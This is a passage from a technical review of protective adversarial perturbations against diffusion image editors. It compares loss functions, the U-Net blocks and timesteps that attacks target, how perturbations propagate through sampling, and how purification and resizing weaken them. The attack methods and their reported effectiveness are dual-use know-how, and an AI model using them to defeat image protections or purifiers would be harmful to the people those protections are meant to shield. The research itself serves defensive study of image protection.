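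A second measure, LPIPS, uses the features of a pretrained network to estimate how different two images look, with 0 for identical images. At 16/255, the LPIPS between edited and original pictures rose from 0.22 to 0.68 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 0.15 to 0.21 for DeepFloyd IF's second stage. Two stronger attacks, one of which optimised the perturbation through the entire editing process, also failed on pixel-space models, although the evidence again consists of pictures. Xue and Chen conclude that pixel-space models are robust enough to use as purifiers.

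The attack succeeded against DiT-XL/2, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. This fits the idea that the encoder is the common weakness, but the comparison isn't controlled because the models also differ in training data and resolution. DeepFloyd IF's second stage has the additional advantage of receiving a separate, unperturbed 64×64 version of the picture as a guide.

Xue and Chen attribute the robustness of pixel-space models partly to training on Gaussian noise of many strengths, which prepares the denoiser for small disturbances. The denoiser in a latent model also trains on this kind of noise, which would also explain why direct attacks on the latent failed.

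### The disturbance inside the U-Net

Yang and colleagues measured how such an attack affects each block of a pixel-space U-Net with 18 downsampling blocks, one middle block and 18 upsampling blocks. They perturbed 200 face images of 256×256 pixels with 150 steps of gradient ascent on the noise-prediction error, using timesteps 1 to 100. They then ran the clean and perturbed versions through the network and recorded the mean squared difference between each block's outputs for the two versions.

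The differences were minimal in the downsampling and middle blocks, peaked about midway through the upsampling path, and shrank again before the output. Yang and colleagues suggest that the disturbance accumulates from block to block until the shallow skip connections weaken it by bringing in features that the perturbation has changed little.

A simple calculation shows how such dilution could work. Suppose the disturbance is 0.4 in the backbone features and 0.02 in the skip features, and each upsampling stage averages the two. The backbone disturbance would fall to 0.21 after one stage, 0.115 after two and 0.068 after three.

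Dilution explains the fall but not the rise, because the backbone features are almost undisturbed when they leave the middle block. The gating described by Kadkhodaie and colleagues may explain the rise, because a slight change in a coarse feature can alter how much skip detail passes through, as in the earlier toy U-Net. Both mechanisms could therefore occur, with gating causing the rise and dilution causing the fall.

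The two explanations lead to different predictions for individual images. If nearly clean skip features dilute the disturbance, it should shrink by a similar proportion in most pictures and most regions. If gating is responsible, the disturbance should be large where a gate is close to opening or closing, and almost absent where the gate is firmly closed. The published curves average over all 200 pictures, so they cannot distinguish the two. The four-run comparison proposed earlier for measuring gating could, using s and b from the clean picture and s′ and b′ from its perturbed version. If the combination of the four runs were far from zero and varied with the picture, that would support gating.

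The peak may also partly reflect the scale of the features, because the measurement uses raw squared differences. A 10 per cent disturbance gives a squared difference of 1 in features of size 10, but only 0.01 in features of size 1. Dividing each squared difference by the squared size of the clean features would remove this effect.

The differences also grew with the timestep, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the increasing weight of the noise. But if both versions of a picture received the same noise, it would cancel out of the difference between the inputs. In that case, the growth would have to come from how the network responds, because the perturbation shrinks slightly as the timestep rises.

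### Does attacking the U-Net work better after all?

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that the denoising process is the most vulnerable part of a latent model. The paper attacks eight components of Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately. Each attack perturbs the picture to move the component's output as far as possible from its output for the clean picture. The attack runs for 15 steps and can change each colour value by up to 0.1. The test set has 100 photographs with five editing prompts each.

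The table gives two scores for the edited images. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and SSIM measures how similar it is in structure to an edit of the clean picture. Lower values of either score mean more disruption.

| Target of the attack | CLIP score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean picture) | 34.74 | 1.000 |
| None (random noise added) | 34.18 | 0.198 |
| Image encoder | 33.82 | 0.226 |
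| U-Net, residual blocks | 29.89 | 0.076 |
| U-Net, self-attention | 32.37 | 0.108 |
| U-Net, cross-attention | 34.48 | 0.250 |
| U-Net, feed-forward layers | 31.72 | 0.096 |
| Decoder | 34.14 | 0.223 |

The attack changes pixels rather than the latent, so in every case the gradients passed through the image encoder before reaching the picture. "Attacking the U-Net" therefore means choosing a perturbation by its effect on the U-Net's features. The encoder could still have amplified that perturbation, and the paper does not report how far the latents moved. The result is compatible with Xue and colleagues' finding that the denoiser resists changes made directly to the latent.

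The encoder attack in this experiment was also weak. By SSIM, it disrupted the edits less than random noise did. PhotoGuard, which pushes the latent towards a chosen target, was very effective when Xue and colleagues ran it for 100 steps. The table shows that U-Net features were a better objective than this encoder loss, but it does not show which components are most vulnerable.

The ranking also depends on the task. In inpainting, where the model fills in part of a picture and keeps the rest, the encoder attack lowered the CLIP score from 34.40 to 33.04, slightly more than the attack on the residual blocks, which lowered it to 33.44. The attack on the residual blocks still lowered SSIM more.

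### What the noise-prediction loss rewards

The success of a feature-level loss raises the possibility that AdvDM's output-level loss is a poor guide to damage. A short derivation supports this. Let x be the original image, δ the perturbation and x̂₀ the clean estimate. The noisy input is xₜ = αₜ(x + δ) + σₜε, and the predicted noise is (xₜ − αₜx̂₀)/σₜ. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

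‖ε̂ − ε‖² = (αₜ²/σₜ²) ‖(x + δ) − x̂₀‖²

This holds for any denoiser. The loss measures how far the denoiser's estimate of the clean image is from the perturbed image, whereas an artist wants that estimate to be far from the original.

If the denoiser removes the perturbation δ completely, x̂₀ = x and the loss is (αₜ²/σₜ²)‖δ‖². If it keeps the perturbation as part of the image, x̂₀ = x + δ and the loss is zero. At timestep 100, removing a change of 0.063 in every colour value, on the −1 to 1 scale, adds about 0.034 per value to the loss. An attack that maximises the loss can therefore raise it with patterns that do no harm because the denoiser removes them.

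A perturbation that made the denoiser return a completely different picture would raise the loss more than fine patterns that the denoiser can remove. But the fine patterns raise the loss easily, and for Gaussian data the ideal noise predictor is most sensitive to exactly such patterns. Gradient ascent may therefore stop at them without reaching the larger increase. This is an inference from the formula, since none of the experiments described here examined why an attack stopped improving.

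Xue and colleagues found, surprisingly, that minimising the noise-prediction error also protects pictures, mainly by blurring the edited images. The derivation may also help to explain this, because the formula implies that a lower loss leaves more of the perturbation in the clean estimate. The perturbations followed the picture's own edges, much like the contour-following patterns that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found a denoiser preserves. Xue and colleagues explain the result differently, saying that minimising the loss pulls the picture towards an average of the training data.

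*Anti-Inpainting* (2025) similarly argues that an attack whose loss uses only the U-Net's output, the predicted noise, misses weaknesses in the features of individual blocks.

### A feature-level attack on pixel-space models

*Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng et al., 2024) tests a different objective on pixel-space models. Its attack, AtkPDM, adds noise to the clean and perturbed pictures at a random timestep, then increases the distance between the two pictures' features in the U-Net's middle block, measured from the features' means and covariances. A second loss keeps the perturbed picture close to the original in the feature space of a pretrained image classifier. An extended version, AtkPDM+, searches in the latent space of an autoencoder separate from the attacked model, which makes the perturbed picture look more natural.

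The middle block makes a better target, plausibly because its gradient reaches the input only through the downsampling path. That gradient doesn't include the fine-scale gradients from the skip connections, which hid the coarse gradients in the toy U-Net. Shih and colleagues do not test this explanation.

They tested the attacks on three models for 256×256 pictures of churches, cats and faces, with 30 pictures per model. Editing started from timestep 500 and used the same random noise for the clean and perturbed versions. In the table, the "input" columns give the LPIPS between the original and perturbed pictures, which should be low. The "edit" columns give the LPIPS between their edited versions, which should be high.

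| Attack | Churches: input | Churches: edit | Cats: input | Cats: edit | Faces: input | Faces: edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise noise-prediction error | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Lower noise-prediction error | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| AtkPDM | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| AtkPDM+ | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The output-level attacks changed the input severely but the edited images only slightly, while AtkPDM did the reverse. On all three models, lowering the noise-prediction error disrupted the edits somewhat more than raising it did, as the derivation suggests, but on cats and faces it also changed the input more.

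An ablation on the church model isolates the effect of the objective, which the table cannot do because its attacks also differ in how they limit visible change. The ablation combines the noise-prediction loss with the classifier-based loss and latent search used in AtkPDM+. Both attacks changed the input by the same amount (LPIPS 0.13), but the feature-level loss disrupted the edited images about four times as much (LPIPS 0.33, compared with 0.08 for the noise-prediction loss).

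The effect can carry over to a model the attacker does not know. Perturbations computed on the church model also disrupted edits by a bedroom model, where the LPIPS fell only from 0.33 to 0.29.

AtkPDM's success seems to conflict with Schaerf and colleagues' finding that replacing the middle block's output in Stable Diffusion makes almost no visible difference, but AtkPDM changes the input picture, so the perturbation can also spread through the downsampling path to the skip features. The middle block may be useful for finding a harmful perturbation even if most of the damage occurs through another route. Repeating the attack and restoring the clean features in either the middle block or the skip connections would show which route carries more of the damage.

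Yang and colleagues measured almost no disturbance in the middle block under their output-level attack, but AtkPDM shows that other perturbations can disturb this part of a U-Net enough to spoil the final image.

### Robustness or a weak objective?

A weak attack loss explains a substantial part of the failure to fool pixel-space models. In the ablation on the church model, changing only the attack loss made a fourfold difference. Xue and Chen's results still hold for the attacks they tried, but they don't establish how pixel-space models respond to perturbations in general.

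Some of the robustness seems to be real. Shih and colleagues also applied AtkPDM to a latent model with church pictures. The visible change to the input was about the same as for the pixel-space model (an LPIPS of 0.24 against 0.26), but the edited images changed much more (0.74 against 0.40). The gap therefore remained under a stronger objective, though it cannot be attributed to the encoder with certainty because the two tests used different models.

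The attacks also worked less well on DeepFloyd IF, a larger pixel-space model that takes text prompts. Neither attack strongly disrupted the edits while keeping the perturbation faint. AtkPDM+ changed the input by 0.06 and the edited images by only 0.10. Lowering the noise-prediction error changed the edited images by 0.36, but it severely damaged the input, changing it by 0.46.

Whether the denoiser inside a latent model is robust remains an open question. Xue and colleagues and Yang and colleagues attacked the latent directly, but both used the noise-prediction error, and the successful feature-level attacks all started from pixels. A stronger test would apply a feature-level loss to the latent itself, with a limit matched to the changes that the image encoder produces. If that attack also failed, it would be much better evidence that the U-Net is robust and that the encoder is the weak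 point.

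## How does a small change spread through the sampling steps?

A change at one sampling step passes through every later step before it reaches the final image, and those steps can strengthen, weaken or redirect it. Its effect depends on when it enters and on its spatial scale. In a U-Net model, uniform shifts have the largest effect when they enter at the very start of sampling, and finer patterns when they enter somewhat later, which fits the coarse-to-fine order of generation. An attacker could in principle differentiate through all the sampling steps, but this takes a lot of memory and the gradients become unstable, so many attacks use shortcuts.

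### The first-order law

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects*, derive how small changes at different steps combine. Number the steps from 1 (mostly noise) to M (the finished image), and let eᵢ be a small change to the result of step i. Let Jᵢ be the matrix of derivatives of that step's result with respect to the noisy image it starts from. To first order, the final image changes by

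δy = Σᵢ J_M ⋯ Jᵢ₊₁ eᵢ

A change at any step passes through every later step, and the contributions from all steps add up. Jᵢ, the Jacobian of step i, combines the denoiser's Jacobian at that step with a term for the noisy image that the sampler carries forward directly. In a latent diffusion model, the decoder's Jacobian multiplies this sum.

Suppose a single pixel value goes through two sampling steps. If the result of step 1 changes by 0.5 and step 2 multiplies that change by J₂ = 0.8, then 0.4 reaches the output. The output changes by 0.8 in total if step 2 adds another change of 0.4, but the two changes cancel if step 2 adds −0.4.

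### Path cost

To compare changes at different steps, Guo and colleagues needed a common measure of their strength. Many samplers add fresh random noise at every step, and a shift is harder to detect where this noise is large. The path cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between complete sampling runs with and without the shifts. If the sampler's noise at step i has variance νᵢ, the path cost is

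C = ½ E Σᵢ ‖eᵢ‖² / νᵢ

With νᵢ = 0.1 at both steps, the two-step example has a path cost of (0.25 + 0.16)/0.2 = 2.05, whether the changes reinforce each other or cancel. The path cost therefore limits how much the output distribution can change but does not determine the actual change. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a 24-step Gaussian model and two sets of shifts, each with a path cost of 2. The output distribution changed by 1.96 when the shifts reinforced each other and by 0 when they cancelled.

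### Which steps are most sensitive?

The main experiment used four models that generate 256×256 ImageNet pictures. ADM is a pixel-space U-Net, JiT-B and JiT-L are pixel-space transformers, and DiT is a latent transformer. The team divided 128 sampling steps into eight windows of 16 and shifted the result of every step in one window by the same pattern. The patterns were a uniform shift and horizontal cosine waves of increasing frequency. Within each model, every shift had the same path cost.

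For each pattern, the team ran the sampler with the shift added and with it subtracted, using the same random noise both times. The table shows how much each pattern changed in ADM's final pictures per unit of shift strength.

| Pattern | Window 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 70.7 | 35.1 | 13.8 | 5.74 | 2.71 | 1.42 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Half a cycle across | 24.9 | 22.4 | 11.0 | 5.07 | 2.53 | 1.36 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
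| 2 cycles across | 6.90 | 9.49 | 6.53 | 3.62 | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 8 cycles across | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Sampling is most sensitive to uniform shifts in the first window and to the finest pattern in the fourth. Even that pattern is fairly coarse, since its 8 cycles across 256 pixels would fit on a 16×16 feature map. The ADM results do not cover the fine texture typical of many adversarial perturbations.

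DiT is most sensitive in window 3 for uniform shifts and in window 5 for a pattern close to the finest that its 32×32 latent can hold. JiT-B is most sensitive in window 1 for every pattern tested.

Responses in the last windows are small partly because the sampler adds little noise there, so a shift with the same path cost has to be smaller. By the paper's formulas, shifts in JiT-B's last window are about a tenth the size of those in its first. JiT-B's response to a uniform shift falls by a factor of 177 between those windows, so the effect of the later steps accounts for the remaining factor of about 18.

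For DiT, the first-order law predicted the correct peak window for all three patterns compared, but it overestimated the peaks. Measured peaks were 37 per cent of the prediction for uniform shifts, 48 per cent for an intermediate pattern and 88 per cent for the finest. The law is exact only for vanishingly small changes, and these shifts were apparently too large for it.

Guo and colleagues tested the law in practice on caching, which saves computation by reusing an old network prediction for several steps. They reused predictions in one window at a time and measured the error in the final picture. Ranking the windows by the error the law predicted nearly matched the measured ranking, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 across the four models. Ranking them by the size of the errors at the steps where they arose worked much worse, and in ADM it almost reversed the order (−0.90). Attacks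 that maximise the noise-prediction error at single timesteps may therefore also be relying on a poor guide to the error in the final picture.

### Why the sensitive window moves

The Gaussian example suggests why finer patterns peak later. For a pattern of variance λ, the Jacobians of an ideal stochastic sampler from timestep t to the end multiply to

αₜλ / (αₜ²λ + σₜ²)

This equals the single-step gain of the clean estimate. An ideal stochastic sampler draws one of the clean images that could have produced xₜ, and those images average to the clean estimate, so the equality also holds for other data, on average over the sampler's noise.

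The gain is largest at αₜ² = 1/(λ − 1). For a strong pattern, this is close to the point where its image power equals the noise power. At higher noise levels, the remaining steps treat most of the change as noise and remove it. Strong patterns reach equal power while the image is still mostly noise, and weaker patterns reach it later in sampling.

This formula matches ADM surprisingly well. With the pattern variances that Guo and colleagues measured in ADM's pictures, it puts the peaks near timesteps 960, 860, 790 and 530, in order from the uniform shift to the finest pattern. These timesteps fall in windows 1, 2, 2 and 4, while the measured peaks are in windows 1, 1, 2 and 4, and the one mismatch is nearly a tie. After adjusting for sampler noise, the formula predicts responses to a uniform shift of about 73, 37, 14 and 6 in the first four windows, close to the measured values. For the finest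 pattern, it predicts about 2.5 in window 4, more than twice the measured response.

An ideal deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, has a different gain for Gaussian data:

√(λ / (αₜ²λ + σₜ²))

This gain is largest at the start of sampling for every pattern with a variance above 1. JiT-B's sampler added little noise in the experiment, so the higher gain at the start may be why its peak stayed in window 1.

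### From the sampler to the input image

The study perturbs the sampling process with fixed wave patterns rather than perturbing the input image with an optimised attack. Its sensitivity measurements therefore do not show which timesteps would be most useful to an attacker. The propagation law still applies to such attacks, but their changes enter the sampling chain differently.

In image-to-image editing, the perturbation δ enters once, before the first denoising step, as a change of αₜδ in the noisy image. The output changes by the product of all the steps' Jacobians times αₜδ. For Gaussian data and an ideal stochastic sampler started at αₜ² = 0.5, 99 per cent of a perturbation along a pattern of variance 100 reaches the edited image, but only 1 per cent along a fine pattern of variance 0.01. A deterministic sampler keeps the square roots of these shares, so about 10 per cent of the fine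 perturbation survives. The choice of sampler could therefore matter greatly for fine perturbations, though this calculation has not been tested on trained models.

Other editors receive the picture as an extra input at every step. One perturbation then causes a change eᵢ at each step, and these changes can reinforce one another. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed the Mean Fluctuation Attack for this case in *Step Vulnerability Guided Mean Fluctuation Adversarial Attack against Conditional Diffusion Models*. They had noticed that shifting the mean of the starting noise by 10 per cent made a model generate a blank picture without texture. Their attack perturbs the input picture to shift the mean of the predicted noise in the same direction at every step.

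The attack has to choose which timesteps to optimise against. Yu and colleagues score the vulnerability of each one by combining three effects:

- Later steps amplify a change made at timestep t by a factor of 1/αₜ, which favours high timesteps.
- The predicted noise responds less to the perturbation at high timesteps. In their measurements, the response fell roughly in a straight line, by 80 per cent over the full range.
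- A perturbation computed at one timestep works best at neighbouring timesteps and less well at distant ones.

Together, these factors put the peak near 0.8T, where T is the highest timestep, so the most vulnerable steps come early in generation. Attacks on single timesteps in three models, one for inpainting and two for enlarging images, also worked best near 0.8T. These results are better evidence than the formula, because its first factor assumes that later noise predictions do not react to the change. In the Gaussian example, a pattern of variance 100 has a gain of only 3.4 at timestep 800, while 1/αₜ is about 26.

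The table shows how the choice of timestep affects results in the inpainting test with thick masks, after 70 attack iterations with a limit of 8/255. A higher Fréchet inception distance means more damage.

| Attack | Timesteps chosen uniformly | Most vulnerable timestep only |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 18.4 | 22.9 |
| Mean Fluctuation Attack | 33.4 | 52.5 |

Without an attack, the distance was 10.6. Concentrating the attack on one timestep worked best for short attacks, but after 1,000 iterations, sampling all timesteps in proportion to their vulnerability did slightly better (63.4 against 59.2).

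Other studies differ on which timesteps to use. The survey *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (2024) describes a study in which low timesteps contributed more. *Copying As Defense* (2026) optimises perturbations for two transformer-based editors only at timesteps 980 to 999, where the image being generated is nearly pure noise. How the model receives the perturbed picture may explain part of the difference. Noise added directly to the picture hides the perturbation at high timesteps, but if the model also receives the picture separately, without noise, the perturbation stays at full strength even at timestep 999.

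### Gradients through a long chain

The most direct attack would maximise the change in the finished image. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient for this attack, needs the intermediate activations from every run of the network, so memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of sampling steps. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which fine-tunes a video model, peak memory rose from 56 to 75 GB when the gradient passed through four denoising steps instead of one.

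The gradients also become unstable because multiplying one Jacobian per step can amplify or shrink them exponentially, as Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*. If every step multiplies one pattern in the gradient by 1.1 and another by 0.9, after 50 steps the factors are about 117 and 0.005. Projected gradient ascent uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which removes the overall scale but not this imbalance, so the amplified pattern determines nearly every sign.

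Fine-tuning methods often avoid both problems by backpropagating only through the last, low-noise steps, according to *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026). This works because every step uses the network's parameters. But a protective perturbation for image-to-image editing enters before the first step, so a gradient that stops partway never reaches it.

An attack can save memory by storing only the noisy images between steps and recomputing each step's activations when the gradient reaches it. *DIA* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2025) uses such a step-by-step calculation to attack DDIM inversion, which runs a deterministic sampler backwards to turn a picture into noise for editing. With one editing method, DIA lowered the CLIP score of the edited pictures from 24.95 to 18.31, while AdvDM lowered it to 22.32. Another editing method was almost unaffected by any of the attacks.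 *IDATA* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an invertible sampler that reconstructs earlier states, which reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 GB. In both methods, the gradient still passes through the same long product of Jacobians.

*SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the sampling chain. The attack runs the editor only to an early state, creates several noisy variants of that state, computes a clean estimate from each, and pushes these estimates away from the latent of a normal edit. The ideal clean estimate is the average of the possible outputs, so the attack can use it instead of running the remaining steps. With the perturbation limited to 8/255, the attack spoiled 90 per cent of edits by Stable Diffusion 3 and 94 per cent by InstructPix2Pix, as judged by two vision-language models. For editing instructions not used to compute the perturbation, the rates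 were 85 and 91 per cent.

### Leaving out the U-Net Jacobian

Differentiating even a single noise prediction takes a lot of computation, so Xue and colleagues left the U-Net's Jacobian out of AdvDM's gradient and passed the error ε̂ − ε directly back to the image encoder.

The idea comes from Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), who used an image diffusion model to create 3D objects in *DreamFusion*. They found that the U-Net Jacobian takes a lot of computation and is poorly conditioned at low noise, meaning that it responds far more strongly to some patterns than to others. The Gaussian example is also poorly conditioned at low noise. Its predicted noise is 100 times more sensitive to a pattern of variance 0.01 than to one of variance 100 when σₜ² = 0.5, and about 8,000 times more sensitive when σₜ² = 0.0025.

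Leaving out the Jacobian has a mathematical justification. For an ideal denoiser, the gradient of −log pₜ(xₜ) with respect to the clean image or latent is αₜε̂/σₜ, which requires the noise prediction but not its derivative. Subtracting ε, which has a mean of zero, reduces the gradient's random variation without changing its average. Apart from a weight for each timestep, the shortened gradient therefore matches this one on average, and moving along it makes the noisy image less probable, which is close to Liang and colleagues' original aim. *Score Jacobian Chaining* (2022) also derives an update for 3D generation that doesn't use the U-Net Jacobian.

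The shortcut should change the balance between scales. In the earlier Gaussian example, the averaged gradient was larger for the fine pattern than for the coarse one only because of the denoiser's Jacobian, so the two gradients are equal without it. In Xue and colleagues' tests on a latent model, however, the attack loss rose in almost the same way with and without the denoiser's Jacobian. They attribute the shortcut's success to the vulnerable encoder, whose Jacobian remains in the gradient. The shortcut cannot be used for feature-level losses, because the gradient of a loss on internal activations has to pass back through the U-Net's layers.

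## How do attacks target features and frequencies, and what survives?

Protective perturbations that use the U-Net's multi-scale structure usually disrupt edits more than AdvDM, which only raises the noise-prediction error. However, these methods differ from AdvDM in several ways, and few experiments isolate the effect of what the loss targets. In the clearest comparison on a latent model, a loss on attention layers did worse than the noise-prediction error and helped only when combined with it. Whether a perturbation survives processing seems to depend more on its spatial frequency than on the loss used to make it. Resizing and compression remove fine patterns before coarse ones, but coarse patterns are easier to see.

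### Features at every level

*Anti-Inpainting* protects photographs against inpainting models, which someone could use to keep a person's face and replace everything around it. *Anti-Inpainting* argues that attacks on the predicted noise alone can miss features elsewhere in the U-Net, from simple patterns to the meaning of the scene.

Its attack therefore records the features after every stage of the U-Net: the input layer, four downsampling blocks, the middle block, four upsampling blocks and the output layer. It first averages the clean picture's features over many random starting latents z, which gives F̄. It then looks for the perturbation that moves the features furthest from this average:

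maximise over δ: ‖F(x + δ, z) − F̄‖²

The last entry in F is the predicted noise, so the loss keeps the usual target and adds to it. Because the loss sums raw squared differences, levels with large feature maps or strong activations probably dominate it.

Two other components make the protection less dependent on the editor's choices. The attack randomly enlarges or shrinks the mask during optimisation. It also skips any starting latent whose features have already moved far from the average, and optimises on those for which the protection is still weak.

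The main test used 42 pictures, each with one mask known to the attack and four unknown ones. Every method could change each colour value by up to 16/255. The LPIPS between inpainted versions of the clean and protected pictures was 0.402 for AdvDM and 0.595 for Anti-Inpainting. But DiffusionGuard, an earlier method that attacks the first denoising steps and varies the mask, reached 0.576, so much of Anti-Inpainting's lead over AdvDM may come from something other than the features. When the editor could try five random seeds and keep the most successful result, DiffusionGuard was slightly ahead (0.434 against 0.408). Anti-Inpainting led in a similar test on faces with twenty seeds (0.466 against 0.386).

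An ablation compared losses built from different combinations of downsampling, middle and upsampling blocks, and features from both the downsampling and upsampling paths were important. None of the losses used the predicted noise alone, so the experiment supports using several levels but does not test the paper's main argument.

### Attention layers

He, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Structure Disruption*, choose a narrower target. An attention layer computes three vectors for its inputs, called queries, keys and values. Comparing a position's query with all the keys gives the weights for averaging the values:

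Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here d is the length of each query and key. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the image. In cross-attention, the keys and values come from the text prompt, which is how the prompt influences the image.

The attack, SDA, perturbs the protected region so that the self-attention queries change as much as possible at the first denoising step:

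maximise over δ: Σₗ ‖Qₗ(x + δ) − Qₗ(x)‖

The sum runs over the U-Net's self-attention layers. The choice of step follows from the coarse-to-fine order of generation. Self-attention maps concentrate on outlines early in sampling. The perturbation has its full strength even at the first step because an inpainting model receives the protected region separately, without added noise.

SDA disrupted inpainting more than four earlier methods did under the same limit on the perturbation's total size. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance between inpainted versions of the clean and protected pictures, with 100 pictures in each dataset.

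| Perturbation | Faces | Animals and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 155 | 65 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 184 | 94 |
| PhotoGuard, full sampling process | 189 | 107 |
| DiffusionGuard | 198 | 99 |
| DDD | 233 | 150 |
| SDA | 265 | 179 |

Random noise alone produces a large distance on faces, so an attack's increase over random noise is more informative than its total distance. When the masks differed from those used in the optimisation, SDA's increase on the second dataset fell from 115 to 61, but SDA still beat the other methods.

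Attention maps support the proposed mechanism. For a protected picture of a dog, the self-attention maps lost the animal's outline early in sampling, and the cross-attention map for the word "dog" no longer concentrated on the animal. But He and colleagues did not test another loss at the same step, so their results do not show whether the advantage comes from the queries or from attacking the first step.

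Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Make the Most of Everything*, did separate the losses. They attack DreamBooth, a procedure that fine-tunes a text-to-image model on a few pictures of one person and links that person to a made-up keyword. Their method combines three objectives:

- The output loss raises the noise-prediction error.
- The self-attention loss moves the self-attention outputs away from those for the clean picture.
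- The cross-attention loss uses an adversarial prompt vector, optimised beforehand to make the model predict noise badly. It makes the perturbed picture with a normal prompt produce cross-attention outputs like those of the clean picture with the adversarial prompt.

Both attention losses apply to layers in the upsampling path. The table gives averages for the fine-tuned models over 32 people and five prompts. The detection column shows how often a detector found no face in a generated picture. Identity similarity measures how closely the detected faces match the real person's, using features from a face-recognition network.

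| Loss | No face detected | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 59% | 0.09 |
| Both attention losses only | 22% | 0.23 |
| Output and self-attention | 81% | 0.08 |
| Output and cross-attention | 66% | 0.09 |
| All three | 93% | 0.06 |

The attention losses clearly help, but they are weak without the output loss, so Tang and colleagues call the output loss the primary one.

The choice of timesteps had an even larger effect. Each update of the full method divides the 1,000 timesteps into 25 equal segments, picks one timestep at random from each, and adds up the gradients. Using a single random timestep per update instead reduced the rate of undetected faces from 93 to 32 per cent. The full method, however, needs 25 times as many gradient computations per update.

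### Fine detail as the purifier's weak point

AntiPure, by Yang and colleagues, addresses the harder case where someone purifies the protected pictures before fine-tuning a model on them. Yang and colleagues reject the approach of making the original perturbation survive purification, because the random variation among purified copies of one picture is far larger than the difference between its clean and perturbed versions. Tracking the full gradient through only five denoising steps of a 2 GB purifier also required up to 25 GB of memory.

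AntiPure instead attacks the purifier, a pixel-space U-Net, so that purification itself damages the picture. Its objective is the purifier's noise-prediction error plus two other terms.

The frequency term increases fine detail in the clean estimate x̂₀. It cuts the estimate into small square patches and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each patch as a sum of wave patterns. It then raises the average coefficient of the patterns that are fine both horizontally and vertically. Yang and colleagues chose this target because purification controls fine detail less tightly than layout. The term rewards only detail still present in the clean estimate, whereas the noise-prediction error can rise with patterns that the denoiser removes.

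The timestep term makes the network's noise prediction at the correct timestep resemble its prediction for the same input with the timestep set to 999, where an ideal denoiser treats nearly the whole input as noise. The term therefore favours pictures that are hard for the network to denoise by the right amount.

The tests used two sets of face photographs, with 50 people in each and four protected pictures per person. The perturbation limit was 16/255 on the −1 to 1 scale, or 8 of the usual 255 brightness steps. Each picture went through 40 purification passes that added noise up to timestep 10, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 was then fine-tuned on each person's pictures with DreamBooth. The table gives the identity similarity between generated and real faces, where lower values mean better protection.

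| Attack | CelebA-HQ | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four earlier methods | 0.642 | 0.592 |
| Purifier's noise-prediction error | 0.629 | 0.596 |
| With the frequency term | 0.625 | 0.564 |
| With the timestep term | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| With both terms (AntiPure) | 0.611 | 0.548 |

The frequency term explains much of the gain on VGGFace2 but little on CelebA-HQ, where only the combination helped clearly. The lead on VGGFace2 also narrowed in an additional comparison, where CAAT, an earlier method that works through cross-attention, reached 0.585.

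These effects are modest. Without protection or purification, the similarity on CelebA-HQ was 0.694, so AntiPure lowered it by 0.083. Purification itself might account for a small part of that reduction, since pictures protected by SimAC, another of the earlier methods, still scored 0.673 after the same purification.

Yang and colleagues say a purifier is difficult to attack because it has no vulnerable image encoder, its parameters stay fixed, and it works only at low timesteps. At timestep 10, the noise hides fine detail but leaves the layout visible, so the purifier can do little to redraw the face. AntiPure produces speckles and patches of unnatural texture instead. Yang and colleagues think these let a viewer recognise a fake but don't conceal the person's identity.

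More purification makes AntiPure stronger. After 10 passes on CelebA-HQ, its identity similarity was 0.636 (lower means a stronger attack), worse than the 0.602 of Anti-DreamBooth, a method that attacks the fine-tuning process. After 40 passes, AntiPure had improved to 0.599, while Anti-DreamBooth had weakened to 0.639. This would be expected if each pass removes part of an ordinary perturbation but gives AntiPure another chance to cause damage.

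The method also requires full access to the purifier because it differentiates through that network. The results held when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 2.1 (0.517 against 0.569 for the best earlier method). But that test used the same purifier, so it does not show what happens if an imitator uses a different one.

### What resizing removes

A protected picture often goes through resizing, which is a much simpler process than purification. Photographs commonly have 10 to 30 megapixels, while current editors work at roughly 0.25 to 4 megapixels and shrink larger inputs. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this shrinking destroys many perturbations.

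If an editor shrinks a picture's height and width by a factor s, the smaller picture can show only spatial frequencies below 1/s of the original maximum. A perturbation with equal power at all frequencies keeps 1/s² of its total power, or one sixteenth at s = 4, so its typical strength per pixel falls by a factor of s. The measurements are close to this rule. A perturbation computed at full resolution changed the edited picture by an LPIPS of 0.157 without resizing, 0.077 at s = 2 and 0.044 at s = 3.

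Even without resizing, the finest patterns have little effect on the edit. The team added noise in narrow frequency bands to eight photographs and edited them with FLUX.2-klein, an editor with a transformer denoiser. Noise at the lowest frequencies changed the edits most, and the effect declined as the frequency rose. The latent changed most at about one fifth of the maximum frequency, so the noise that changes the latent most does not always change the edit most.

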